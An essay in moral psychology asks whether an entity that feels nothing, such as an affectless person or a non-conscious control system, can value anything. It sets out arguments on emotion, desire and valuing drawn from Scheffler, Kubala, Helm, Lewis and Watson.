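# Can an entity that feels nothing value anything? Emotion, desire and the motivation of moral action

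## What valuing and feeling mean, and the argument that links them

People usually have feelings about the things they value, such as a friendship, a craft or a stretch of country. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether these feelings are part of valuing or only accompany it. The question belongs to moral psychology, the branch of philosophy that studies the states of mind behind evaluation and moral conduct. It is related to an older dispute about whether thought alone can move anyone to act. An entity that feels nothing is a test case for both. If feeling is part of valuing, or if nobody acts without feeling, then such an entity has no values, even if its preferences are well ordered.

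Suppose a woman, Ines, lives beside an old forest, and a control system that feels nothing allocates water and fire crews across the same district. Both always choose to protect the forest. Ines, for example, votes against the new road and turns down a good offer for her land. Suppose also that the two would choose alike in any situation. Whatever Ines has that the system lacks must then be something other than her choices. She may believe that the forest is worth protecting, and she may want it to survive. In a dry August she dreads the smell of smoke, and if the forest burned she would grieve. How much of this does valuing the forest require?

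### Four things the word "values" covers

Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, point out that people use "values" both for what they deem good, such as knowledge or justice, and for the ideals that guide someone's conduct, such as reliability or integrity. We can't tell from either use what state of mind the person is in, and there are at least four candidates.

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher. On the thinnest reading, a preference is just a stable pattern of choice, which both Ines and the system have. A desire is a state that, together with beliefs about means, disposes its owner to act. Ines wants the forest to survive and believes that a firebreak would help, so she digs one. Unlike a desire, a preference always compares options, so someone can prefer a filling to an extraction and want neither. To judge something valuable is to believe that it is good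 or important. Valuing something is a lasting attitude of holding it important, and it is hard to say what that attitude adds to preference, desire and value judgment.

In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang challenges the view that to value something is just to want it and judge it good. Peta and Peter are both eating ice cream sandwiches, and both judge them good for the same reasons (they taste delicious and, the two believe, supply plenty of vitamins). Peter comes every Sunday for those reasons and would be upset if his health forced him to stop. Peta is eating one because her friends bet that she would, and without the bet she would hardly ever buy one. She wants the sandwich and judges it good, but the desire and the judgement merely happen to occur together, and Zhang doubts that this amounts to genuine valuing.

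A person can also judge something good without valuing it. Zhang describes a music lover who has studied death metal in a college class, gone to several concerts and concluded that it is good music, but not for her, because the headaches aren't worth it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, cites two philosophers who draw the same distinction: Gary Watson, who came to think that his earlier work had conflated valuing with judging good, and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who contrasts judging the Icelandic sagas valuable with being emotionally invested in them. Kubala attributes the difference to people's limited time and emotion, which restrict how many things they can value but not, in principle, how many they can judge valuable.

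Kubala also argues for the reverse, that someone can value a thing without judging it valuable. In one example, Rafael thinks that spectator sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, he starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players, and he is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He thinks his frustration is perfectly appropriate, but he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football anyway. This conclusion depends on counting emotional and motivational dispositions as enough for valuing, and a philosopher who thinks the judgement is essential will say that Rafael is merely hooked. This direction therefore seems less secure than the other, since the death metal case does not need that assumption.

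So Ines plausibly has all four attitudes towards the forest. The system has preferences, but whether it has anything more depends partly on what desire and belief require and partly on feeling.

### Affect, valence, emotion and feeling

Affect includes pleasure, displeasure, emotions and moods. These states share valence, a positive or negative character. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives watching a film that makes you cry as an example of an affective event, and says that adding two and two or seeing an unremarkable chair generally is not one.

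Philosophers agree on little else about valence. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists three places where they have located it: in the content of a mental state, in the attitude its owner takes to that content, or in the role the state plays in the wider mind. In *On Valence*, Carruthers compares the theory that valence is a kind of command about an experience ("more of this!") with the theory that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism, and favours the second. The choice matters for entities that feel nothing, because if valence is only a role, it is at least an open question whether an unconscious state could play it.

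Valence is also distinct from a belief about value. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on valence in language models, distinguishes valence, beliefs about value and desire from one another. A person can want something badly, get it, know that she has it, and feel little or no pleasure, as plausibly happens in some addictions.

A feeling is a conscious affective experience, but an emotion is more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her face changes, she is inclined to flee, and her attention fixes on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these components make her state fear. Some define emotions as feelings, others as evaluations, and others as motivational states. On the last two definitions, fear may not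 require the unpleasant feeling.

Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, separate two claims that are easily confused. Nearly all philosophers accept that a person can be afraid of a bear without noticing her fear, because her attention is on the bear. Far fewer accept that a person can undergo an emotion while feeling nothing at all, although some psychologists find it useful to distinguish having an emotion from feeling it.

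Emotions in this sense are episodes: they start, swell and fade. Deonna and colleagues contrast them with lasting dispositions. "Sam is angry with his father" may mean that Sam is fuming now, or that he tends to get angry with his father, which can be true while he is asleep. A lasting disposition to have a range of emotions about one object, as love or hatred is, is a sentiment. (Usage varies. *Value and the regulation of the sentiments* (2013) reserves the word for the short bouts.)

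Ines values the forest even while she is asleep or doing her accounts, so valuing it cannot consist in a feeling she is having at the time. At most it includes a disposition to have feelings, and that disposition does not itself feel like anything. An entity that "feels nothing" therefore has to mean one with no capacity for feeling, because everyone feels nothing about most things most of the time.

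### Three entities that might be said to feel nothing

An affectless person is an imagined conscious being that perceives, thinks and acts but has no affective experience. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such a being a philosophical Vulcan, though he notes that the Vulcans of *Star Trek* have emotions and have learned to control them. He imagines that philosophical Vulcans never eat for enjoyment and never show anger or joy, but may pursue goals such as advancing science because they judge those goals important. Other philosophers doubt that such a being could want anything.

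The forest system is a different sort of thing. It has no consciousness at all, so it lacks conscious thought as well as feeling.

Some real people have reduced emotion. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of positive experience. He also mentions anhedonia, a syndrome associated with major depression in which people lose much or all of their ability to feel pleasure. He knows of no human who lacks affect entirely.

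We need further argument to extend a conclusion about one of these cases to another. If the affectless person values the forest because she consciously judges it important, that gives us no reason to think the control system values anything, unless an unconscious state can be a judgement of the relevant kind. If the system values nothing because nothing unconscious can have beliefs, that reason doesn't apply to the affectless person, who has beliefs.

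Evidence from human patients has its own limits. If someone with very little feeling still values her children, perhaps a little feeling is enough. Her valuing may also depend on attachments she formed when she felt more. If a person with anhedonia stops caring about her work, the missing pleasure may not be the cause, because some analyses of the syndrome put more weight on lost motivation. Of the three cases, only human patients can be studied experimentally, so the results are useful, but they are only indirect evidence about a total absence of feeling.

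### Valuing, mattering and having a good of one's own

Chalmers uses the affectless person to settle a different question, whether she has moral status, meaning that she matters in moral decisions for her own sake. He thinks she matters about as much as an ordinary human being. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that moral status requires some capacity for pleasure or displeasure, so she has none. They could disagree about this and still agree completely about what she values. The two questions can also have different answers. The forest values nothing, but on one common view of environmental value, which Chalmers mentions, trees matter to some degree in their own right.

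Whether anything is good or bad for an entity is a further question. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that an affectless life may contain nothing good or bad in itself, and that this lack may be bad for the person compared with the life she could have had. Others would then have strong moral reasons to give her the capacity for feeling, and it is hard to see why they would if she doesn't matter. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent's autonomy could merit respect even if nothing could be good or bad for that agent. Valuing things and having a welfare might therefore each occur without the other.

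### The argument in numbered premises

The argument that an entity without feelings has no values concerns valuing only. It begins from the definition:

1. An entity that feels nothing has no capacity for conscious affective experience.

From here there are three routes to the conclusion. The constitution route relies on what valuing consists of:

2. To value something is, in part, to be disposed to have emotions about it.
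3. An entity can have emotions only if it can feel them.
4. So an entity that feels nothing values nothing (from 1, 2 and 3).

Premise 2 is intuitive. If Ines watched the forest burn without dismay, her neighbours would wonder whether she had ever really valued it. Some philosophers, including Samuel Scheffler, hold that valuing requires a susceptibility to emotion. Premise 3 is easier to dispute, because anyone who thinks that emotions are fundamentally evaluations or motivational states may allow unfelt ones. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen takes seriously the possibility of individuals who have emotions and sentiments but no consciousness.

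The dependence route starts from value itself:

5. Things have value only through emotional responses to them.
6. If so, an entity can value something only if it is capable of such responses.
7. So an entity that feels nothing values nothing (from 1, 3, 5 and 6).

The bluntest version of premise 5 is what Tappolet and Rossi call simple subjectivism, the view that to be good is just to be the object of someone's approval. *Value and emotions* also discusses a milder view, on which something is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to it. Premise 6 looks like the weak point, because even if the forest has value only because human beings respond to it, more argument is needed to show that an entity without those responses could not consider the forest important.

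The motivation route goes by way of action:

8. To value something is, in part, to be disposed to act for its sake.
9. Only an entity with desires can act for the sake of anything.
10. Only an entity that can feel has desires.
11. So an entity that feels nothing values nothing (from 1, 8, 9 and 10).

Premise 9 is based on David Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone. Premise 10 comes from theories on which to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleasure or satisfaction at getting it or at the prospect of getting it. This route has the most drastic consequences. If both premises are true, the control system never acts for the sake of anything, and when it dispatches fire crews it is no more performing an action than a thermostat valve is when it opens. The constitution route is much more modest, since it allows that the system could have beliefs, desires and goals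 of every kind.

The routes are largely independent of one another. If neuroscientists proved that wanting can occur with no capacity for pleasure, premise 10 would be false and the system might have desires, but this would not settle whether valuing includes emotion. If valuing turned out to be a suitable combination of desire and judgement, with no emotion in it, premise 2 would be false. Premise 10 would still threaten the claim that the system can value things, because valuing would include desire. If values are as objective as shapes or protons, as some realists believe, premise 5 is false, but that leaves open what Ines's attitude to an objectively valuable forest consists of.

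The exception is premise 3, which the constitution and dependence routes both need. A good case for unfelt emotions would therefore damage both routes, but not the motivation route. An opponent needs only one sound route, so someone who thinks that an entity without feelings can have values has to find a false premise in every one. Even refuting every route would show only that these arguments fail. Showing that the system, or the affectless person, values the forest would also require a positive account of valuing.

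## Accounts on which valuing includes emotion

Samuel Scheffler has offered a positive account of valuing that gives emotion a central place. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, call him arguably the most influential of the philosophers who stress the dispositions involved in valuing. On his account, valuing something for its own sake involves at least:

1. believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
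2. being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the circumstances;
3. being disposed to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate;
4. being disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

### The four conditions at the opera

Kubala illustrates the conditions with Tomas, who values going to the opera. Tomas meets the first condition if he thinks opera worthwhile, and the second if he is prone to emotions such as ecstasy at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather stops a performance. The third requires his disappointment to seem fitting to him, which excludes a man who is embarrassed by his own sadness in the third act or troubled by how much he minds missing out on tickets for a premiere. Tomas meets the fourth if he gives opera some weight in his plans, for example by keeping Thursday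 evenings free and counting a nearby opera house as a reason to take a flat.

Without the third condition, a stray reaction could pass for a sign of valuing. For example, a man with no interest in opera might weep at a finale because he had bad news that morning. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a discussion of the philosopher David Velleman, describes a parallel case in which something you wouldn't normally find funny seems funny for a moment, though it isn't funny by the standards of your own sense of humour.

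Scheffler criticizes philosophers who identify valuing with a single attitude. Michael Smith takes valuing something to be believing it valuable, and David Lewis takes it to be desiring to desire it. According to Jahn and Beck, Scheffler objects that all such theories leave out emotional vulnerability, and he blames the omission on "the temptations of bad theory".

The omission might matter. Suppose Tomas has no emotions about opera but keeps his belief and desires. He still thinks opera worthwhile, wants to go and keeps his Thursdays free. Then the opera house burns down and the company disbands. Tomas notes that he can no longer get one of the things he wanted, and he takes up chess. He isn't sorry, and he wouldn't have been glad if the fire brigade had saved the building. Most people would conclude that opera never mattered much to him. Giving him a stronger desire, or a desire to have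 that desire, wouldn't help, because he could lose what he wanted in either case just as calmly.

This is a good reason to doubt that Tomas values opera, but it is less clearly a reason to make emotion part of valuing. His calm about the fire is evidence about his attitude to opera only because he gets upset about other things. The example therefore supports a claim that Scheffler's critics can accept, which is that when someone has emotions, their indifference to a loss is evidence that they didn't value what was lost.

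The same doubt arises about a test that Kubala uses. He writes that when we value something only as a means, we would give it up without a sense of loss if we could get the same benefits elsewhere. By this test, a person who never has a sense of loss would seem to value everything merely as a means. But suppose she is offered another pastime that would do her just as much good, and she keeps going to the opera. Her choice looks like evidence that she wants opera for its own sake, and the test as worded doesn't take it into account.

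*What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?* (2026) adopts the working assumption that valuing involves at least distinctive emotional dispositions towards its object. It asks how you would find out whether you value philosophy or are only doing it for the money. One natural method is to imagine giving it up and see how much you would mind. That could work equally well whether minding is part of valuing or only a reliable effect of it. As Jahn and Beck point out, Scheffler writes that valuing "involves" the four elements, which could mean that they are parts of valuing or that they usually accompany it.

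### Kubala's case against the first condition

An affectless person seems able to meet the first condition, because it requires only a belief. Kubala thinks it is the only one of the conditions that isn't necessary for valuing. He makes two points with the example of Rafael, who gets caught up in football during the European Cup.

At first, Rafael doesn't notice that his attitude to football has changed, and he hasn't reconsidered his low opinion of it. Kubala calls this Ignorance. A defender of Scheffler can answer that Rafael is at least disposed to believe that football is valuable, and would believe it if he thought about it. Kubala replies that the only grounds for thinking he has this disposition are his new emotions and habits, since his last conscious opinion was the opposite. The emotions and habits would then explain why we attribute the value judgement to him, so the judgement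 could hardly be the basis of his valuing.

Later a friend points out the pattern, and Rafael still says that football isn't a worthy pursuit. Kubala calls this Denial. Rafael might value only the excitement of the tournament, which he does think is good because it brings people together. Kubala replies that if Rafael keeps watching matches and caring about the results after the tournament ends, the excitement wasn't what he valued. Kubala adds the case of a trashy television show. Its viewer looks forward to it, would be upset if the network cancelled it, and feels no conflict about this, but he can't name anything good about it. He isn't watching it just to relax, since he admits that other shows would probably relax him more.

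The weak point is the third condition. An opponent will say that nobody can experience an emotion as appropriate without thinking well of its object. Kubala replies that anger seems appropriate when someone insults us, although we think the insult is bad. But the opponent can answer that anger seems appropriate because we think the insult is bad, so sadness at a show's cancellation may seem appropriate only if we think the show was good in some way. Kubala's remaining reply is that the cancellation would seem to merit sadness even if the only reason were his own emotional susceptibility to the show. It is debatable whether that would make the sadness *merited* rather than just predictable.

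Jahn and Beck quote Scheffler as conceding that the first condition may be redundant. Some philosophers think that believing something valuable partly consists in believing that one's emotions about it are merited. On that view the third condition already covers the first, and Scheffler says that these philosophers can delete the first. He keeps it because he doesn't want his account to depend on the claim that valuing something comes before believing it valuable and explains that belief.

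Deleting the first condition weakens the case that an entity without feelings can value anything. It removes the condition such an entity could most easily satisfy, and two of the remaining three concern emotion. Still, Kubala shows at most that Rafael can value football without a value judgement. He doesn't show that only emotion could replace that judgement. Someone might hold that there are two ways to value, Rafael's way and another that relies on judgement and commitment.

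### Modes of valuing, patterns, caring and sentiments

Other philosophers agree with Scheffler that emotion belongs in valuing but give it a different place there.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that there are different modes of valuing. We love our children, respect our colleagues, honour the dead and use our tools. Each mode combines characteristic ways of perceiving, feeling, deliberating and acting. A father who loves his son, for example, notices when the boy is quiet, worries about him, and treats the boy's interests as reasons to act. Some modes also require other people. Honouring a guest depends on gestures that a community understands as honour. On Anderson's account, the emotions we should expect from someone who values a thing depend on the mode in which they value it.

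In *Emotional Reason* (2001), Bennett Helm argues that for something to matter to a person is for it to be the common focus of a pattern of emotions. Suppose Ines smells smoke near her forest and is afraid. Her fear is about the fire, but she is afraid *for* the forest. Helm thinks this commits her to other emotions. If the wind turns, she should be relieved; if a camper started the fire carelessly, she should be angry with him; if the trees burn, she should grieve. If she felt nothing more however things turned out, she would be making a rational mistake, much like someone who asserts a claim and ignores what follows from it. A missed reaction or two doesn't destroy the pattern.

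Helm calls emotions "felt evaluations". To be afraid for the forest is to be pained by the danger to it, so the pattern consists of pleasures and pains. He also distinguishes valuing from caring more generally. Someone values a thing when it belongs to her conception of a life worth living, and this shows in emotions about herself such as pride and shame. Ines might care about a houseplant and feel no shame when it dies of neglect, but she would be ashamed if she sold her land to the road builders.

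Jeffrey Seidman holds in *Valuing and Caring* (2009) that valuing something is the same as caring about it. (Harry Frankfurt also makes caring central, but he explains it mainly in terms of desires.) For Seidman, caring has an emotional side, which consists of dispositions to feel emotions such as hope, fear and disappointment about the thing, and a cognitive side, which is a disposition to believe that the thing gives one reasons to act and to feel. This view seems able to accommodate Rafael, since he can believe that tonight's match gives *him* a reason to stay in while denying that football is worth anyone's time.

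Rossi and Tappolet (2026), in *Valuings as Sentiments*, hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it. They reject all the standard candidates: desires, desires about desires, beliefs about value, caring, and combinations of these. They argue that earlier affective accounts went wrong by picking out one affective state, usually care. On their view, there are as many ways to value as there are types of sentiment. This pluralism is more narrowly emotional than Anderson's, which includes deliberation and conduct as components of valuing. Their thesis presumably needs some restriction or a broad sense of "valuing", because hatred is also a sentiment and few people would say that they value what they hate.

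These accounts disagree about how many kinds of valuing there are and what each involves. They agree that a belief or ordinary desire without an emotional disposition is not enough for the kinds of valuing people usually mean when they talk about what matters to them. The disagreement affects how far someone without emotions falls short of valuing. She may have most of the ingredients if valuing has several, but she lacks it entirely if it is a sentiment.

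### Barak's depression

Jahn and Beck describe a man, Barak, who loses his emotions. He is in a long partnership with Abby. In the early years he works hard to resolve tensions, shares in the ups and downs of her life and takes her needs seriously in his decisions. Then he runs into trouble at work, loses touch with close friends and has health problems. He begins to forget what Abby needs, and her good and bad news affects him less. When they talk about it, he tells her that he still values the partnership. Later he becomes seriously depressed. He has lost nearly all the dispositions that go with valuing a partner, including the practical ones, but if asked, he would still say sincerely that he values the relationship.

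Jahn and Beck think people can reasonably disagree in some cases about whether a person values something, because they are relying on two different conceptions of valuing. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, to value something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the behavioural, emotional and deliberative dispositions characteristic of valuing it. A person who values nature, for instance, is disposed to support policies that protect it, to feel sad at its destruction, and to consider its interests when deciding how to live. On the layer-account, to value something is to have an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable. The dispositions are normally effects of that state, so they are evidence of valuing but not part of it.

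While Barak is well, both accounts imply that he values the partnership. At the time of the conversation, the surface-account does not settle whether he values it, because he has lost some dispositions and kept others. Once he is seriously depressed, the surface-account implies that he no longer values it. On the layer-account he may still value it, because his sincere statement is evidence that the representation has survived.

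Jahn and Beck argue that Barak's depression has removed his disposition to give Abby's needs special weight, and not just hidden it as packing material hides the fragility of a glass. A drug might bring all his dispositions back, but they distinguish the disposition he has lost from the disposition to give her needs special weight *when not depressed*. They take the first to be what matters, though they admit that philosophers disagree about this. The affectless person can't claim that her emotional dispositions are only hidden anyway, because she never had any for an illness to hide or a drug to restore.

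But her conduct, unlike Barak's, is intact. Jahn and Beck briefly consider almost exactly her case, an agent who has the behavioural and deliberative dispositions for valuing a partnership but none of the emotional ones. They write that one *could* conclude that such an agent doesn't value it. They are right to be cautious, because "to a sufficient degree" doesn't specify how to count the dispositions. If valuing requires some from each of the three classes, she values nothing. If only the total matters, a partner who feels nothing but never forgets a promise might count as valuing the partnership more than an emotional partner who often forgets.

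Jahn and Beck suggest that the choice between the two accounts depends largely on what we want to use the concept of valuing for, and the choice of weights within the surface-account seems to depend on this too. The surface-account is modelled on dispositional theories of belief, whose defenders often say that their view helps us predict what people will do when it matters. For predicting conduct, the affectless partner's steady behavior should count heavily. But Abby might want to know whether her partner would miss her, and then the missing emotions are decisive. Jahn and Beck also notice an awkward circularity, since to decide which purposes matter most we have to consult what we value, which is what we wanted to use the concept to identify.

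The layer-account leaves more room for an entity without emotions to value things. If the underlying state is a belief, as Smith thinks, the entity can have it. If it is a special kind of desire, the entity can have it provided that the desire doesn't itself require feeling. The lack of emotion then means only that one of valuing's usual effects is missing. But the layer-account doesn't guarantee this result. Some philosophers think that emotions are perceptions of value, and Carruthers holds that valence represents how good or bad things are for the organism. Someone who thought that only an affective state could represent a thing as valuable in the right way could accept the layer-account and still conclude that the entity values nothing.

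The layer-account makes it too easy to claim to value something. A man who has neglected his partner for twenty years, though no illness explains it, can also say sincerely that he values her. If his statement is good evidence of the underlying state, he does value her, which many people will find hard to accept. The affectless person's claim is much better supported than his, because her conduct and deliberation are evidence for it as well as her statement.

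### Whether an emotion must be felt

So far "emotion" has meant something a person feels. If emotions can be unfelt, an entity that cannot feel might still satisfy Scheffler's second condition, or have sentiments in Rossi and Tappolet's sense. Whether emotions can be unfelt depends on what they are.

On feeling theories, an emotion is a conscious experience. William James defended the best-known version in 1884, holding that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. He argued that if we imagine a strong emotion, such as rage, and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms, including the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the urge to strike, the rage is gone and only a cool judgement that someone deserves punishment remains. If he is right, the idea of unfelt grief is contradictory.

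Functional theories define an emotion by its typical causes and effects. Fear, for example, is the state that signs of danger produce and that narrows attention to the danger, prepares the body for flight and makes escape more urgent than other goals. A functionalist can reply to James that his cool judge lacks the functional role of rage as well as its feeling, since the judge presumably has no racing heart, narrowed attention or urge to strike. To test whether feeling is essential, we would have to remove only the feeling and leave the entire role in place, and it is much less obvious what we should say about that case.

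According to appraisal theories, emotions depend on evaluations of how events bear on one's concerns. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, for example, links sadness to appraising something as an irrevocable loss. Humbert-Droz (2023), reviewing a book by Lepine that defends Lazarus's approach, reports Lepine's view that emotions differ from the rest of cognition because their processing is evaluative. That criterion does not obviously require the processing to be conscious. However, many appraisal theorists treat feeling as one of several components of an emotion, so for them an unfelt emotion would be incomplete at best.

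Appraisal theories also risk making emotion too similar to value judgement to help explain valuing. If any judgement that a loss is bad counted as sadness, the affectless person would be sad whenever she judged something to be a loss, and Scheffler's second condition would add little to his first. The second condition is interesting only if an emotion does more than a value judgement, so an unfelt emotion would have to arise without her choosing it, take over her attention, influence her expectations and persist for a while even when she could see no use in it.

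In *Conceptual Foundations of Affective Polarization*, Álvarez-González and Roige argue that work on affect uses two distinct notions, one that identifies affective states by their functional profile and one that identifies them by how they feel. They argue that neither can be derived from the other because conscious experience is difficult to explain in functional terms, a problem known as the explanatory gap. If they are right, the question of whether unfelt grief is really grief may have no single answer, since it would be affect in the first sense but not the second. Experiments on affect that people fail to report wouldn't by themselves settle which sense matters for valuing.

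Helm's account of valuing explicitly requires felt emotion, since his patterns consist of felt pleasures and pains. Scheffler's wording also suggests feeling, because his second and third conditions both refer to *experiencing* emotions. In his account, emotions keep the person's attention on the valued thing, make it hard to ignore what happens to it, and move the person to protect it. An unfelt state with the right effects could do all this, but it seems unable to make the loss hurt. Feeling is therefore indispensable if being vulnerable to the loss of opera means that Tomas would suffer from it, but not if it means that the loss would disrupt his thoughts, plans and habits in ways he couldn't simply switch off.

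A state with *exactly* the same causes and effects as human grief is also harder to imagine than it sounds. One effect of grief is that the grieving person believes she is in pain and says so, so a perfect functional copy of Ines would insist that the fire broke her heart. The affectless person knows and says that she feels nothing, which means her states can match ours only in part. A functional theorist therefore has to decide how much of the functional role is enough, and the surface-account has much the same difficulty with "a sufficient degree".

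### An affectless astronomer

Maren is a hypothetical person who is devoted to science but feels no emotion about anything, including galaxies and her own research. She judges it important to understand how galaxies form. She has turned down better-paid work, spends most nights at the telescope, and once withdrew a celebrated paper because she found an error in it. When the telescope's main mirror cracks, she orders a new one.

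Maren meets Scheffler's first and fourth conditions as well as anyone could, but she fails the second. The third is odder, because she may believe that joy would be the fitting response to a discovery, and she can explain why, but she has no joy to experience as fitting. If all four conditions are necessary, she doesn't value science. Jahn and Beck quote Scheffler's remark that believing something valuable may already bring "some degree of emotional vulnerability", which might mean that she fails even the first condition. The remark is plausible as a generalisation about human beings, but if it were a necessary truth, Maren wouldn't really believe that astronomy is important, even though she can state the belief, defend it and revise it when given a good argument.

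Anderson's account gives a more mixed result. Maren values the telescope in the mode of use, since she treats it as a means to her ends. She might also respect the standards of her discipline, as her withdrawal of the paper suggests, if respect is possible without its emotional part. She can't love her subject or feel awe at the sky. Seidman would allow that she has the cognitive half of caring, because she believes that astronomy gives her reasons to act, but without the other half she doesn't care about science and so doesn't value it. Rossi and Tappolet's account doesn't include a separate cognitive half that she could have, and on Helm's account neither science nor her own survival matters to her.

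Helm's verdict is hard to accept because Maren has given up more for astronomy than most astronomers who love it. Helm can reply that pursuing something single-mindedly doesn't mean it matters to you, and that we are reading ordinary human motives into Maren because in ordinary people only love or ambition would produce such a life. This reply has some force, but it also weakens his own case. If our intuitions about Maren are unreliable because she is so unlike us, then so is our intuition that a calm person doesn't really value what she has lost.

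On the surface-account, whether Maren values science depends on whether her behaviour and deliberation can make up for the class of dispositions she lacks. On a layer-account that identifies valuing with a belief, she values science, and her lack of emotion is no more relevant than a lack of tears would be in someone with damaged tear ducts.

All these verdicts assume that Maren has no emotions of any kind, but "affectless" rules out only feeling, and two quite different people fit that description. Suppose that when the mirror cracks, one Maren can't concentrate on her other work for a week. She keeps thinking about the accident, avoids the colleague who dropped the wrench, and sleeps badly, all without any unpleasant experience. The other Maren files the insurance claim and starts on the next paper within the hour. On a feeling theory of emotion, neither is upset, so both fail Scheffler's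 second condition. On a functional theory, the first Maren may well be upset, and she could then meet that condition and have a sentiment towards her work. The second Maren would still do neither.

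## Accounts on which valuing needs no emotion

Several influential theories of valuing don't mention emotion. Their proponents wanted to explain how a desire can move someone to act without expressing anything she values. An addict who hates his habit still wants the drug, so valuing must involve more than wanting. Each theory identifies what the addict's desire lacks as a further desire, a judgement or a plan, rather than a feeling. Maren, the astronomer who feels nothing, should therefore be able to value things according to all of them.

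Most of these theories are based on desire, and some philosophers deny that anyone can desire things without feeling. Suppose for now that Maren can. She wants to understand how galaxies form, in the sense that this aim and her beliefs about telescopes lead her to go up the mountain every night.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt opened this line of thought in a 1971 paper on free will. Its main idea, which Helm sets out in *Freedom of the Heart* before arguing against it, is the second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you. A smoker who wants her desire to quit to prevail over her craving has one, even if she gives in to the craving. A "wanton", who has no second-order volitions, can work out how to get what he wants but doesn't care which of his inclinations is the strongest.

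In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a father who loves his son but finds in himself, for no reason he can see, a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but the father doesn't really want his son dead, and on Frankfurt's view the desire gives him no reason to fire his pistol, not even a weak reason outweighed by better ones. Frankfurt writes that the desire revolts the father, but his theory requires only that the father refuse it any place among his priorities, which a father who felt nothing could also do.

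David Lewis used the idea to define valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who craves his high but wants to be rid of the craving. The addict doesn't currently want a sober, ordinary state of mind, but he wants to want it. So by Lewis's definition he values sobriety and doesn't value the high, which seems right. Lewis also considered whether valuing might be a feeling, but rejected this because the feelings people have about what they value are too diverse. That is a fair objection to identifying valuing with any one feeling, but not to the accounts of Scheffler or of Rossi and Tappolet, which allow for many different emotions.

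Maren meets Lewis's condition if she wants to go on being someone who wants to understand galaxies. This seems to require no feeling beyond what desire itself requires. How much feeling desire requires may depend on Chris Heathwood's distinction between two senses of the word, which Jahn and Beck describe. In the merely behavioural sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to get, while in the richer sense she desires only what genuinely attracts her, with something like enthusiasm. If Lewis's condition requires the richer kind of desire, Maren may not meet it. His example of the addict who wants to want sobriety doesn't settle which kind is required, because it works whether that wish is passionate or cool.

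The usual objection to defining valuing as a second-order desire is that people can want to desire things they don't value. A dinner guest may wish he wanted the kidneys his host has cooked, because his appetite would please her, and yet not value kidneys. A defender of Lewis can restrict the definition to people who want the desire for its own sake. Gary Watson's objection to Frankfurt is harder to answer. Watson asked why a person's second-order desire, which is still only a desire, should count as more his own than the desire it is about. A man might have several second-order desires and not care which of them prevails. Adding third-order desires only raises the same question again.

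### Imagining what something is like

The second part of Lewis's theory is about which things are values. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that we can get. If someone says he values a life without law, custom or love but has never tried to picture one, his opinion is poor evidence that such a life is valuable. To get better evidence, he would have to imagine living it in some detail and then see whether he wanted to want it.

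The acquaintance that Lewis asks for involves feeling, because a large part of what friendship is like is how it feels to have a friend's company, or to miss it. People presumably imagine such feelings by drawing on ones they have had, and Maren has had none. She could recite everything psychologists know about friendship and still lack this acquaintance.

This is less of a problem for her than it first seems, because the condition determines what counts as a value, not who counts as valuing. Lewis's addict values sobriety whether or not he can vividly imagine it. Maren can likewise value astronomy, but she lacks one way to check whether it deserves to be valued. Even that loss is partial, because she can imagine the look of a spiral arm, the steps of a calculation, or the moment when two sets of measurements agree. She can't imagine the joy another astronomer would feel at that moment. If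 that joy is part of what makes a life in science worth wanting, she doesn't fully know what such a life is like. A colour-blind curator likewise doesn't fully know what a Titian is like, but nobody concludes from this that the curator has no values.

It is also doubtful that ideal imagining would settle what has value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, points out that someone can be concerned to keep her surroundings spotless while doubting that spotlessness has great value. Lewis saw no reason to believe in such a gap unless someone described a specific case in convincing detail. This case is at least easy to understand. If people can sensibly doubt the worth of what they are disposed to value, they need another way to assess it, which Maren may be able to use as well as anyone.

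### Valuing as a judgement

Watson proposed in 1975 that valuing is closely tied to judging. He imagined a woman who, while bathing a screaming child, has a sudden urge to drown it. She doesn't think that drowning the child would be good in any respect, so the urge, however strong, has nothing to do with her values. In a passage that Jahn and Beck quote, Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends he would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Maren always meets the condition of being cool.

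Watson retracted this view in 1987 because, in the words Kubala quotes, judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation". He also noticed that people can do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, without thinking it the best thing they could do and without any regret.

Maren's case supports the retraction. She may judge marine biology to be just as important as astronomy, although she has never spent a free evening on it. If valuing something were judging it good, she would value the two equally, which is a strange description of her life. The judgement theory implies that she values astronomy, but it can't explain what sets astronomy apart for her. Since she has no feelings, it must be something other than a feeling.

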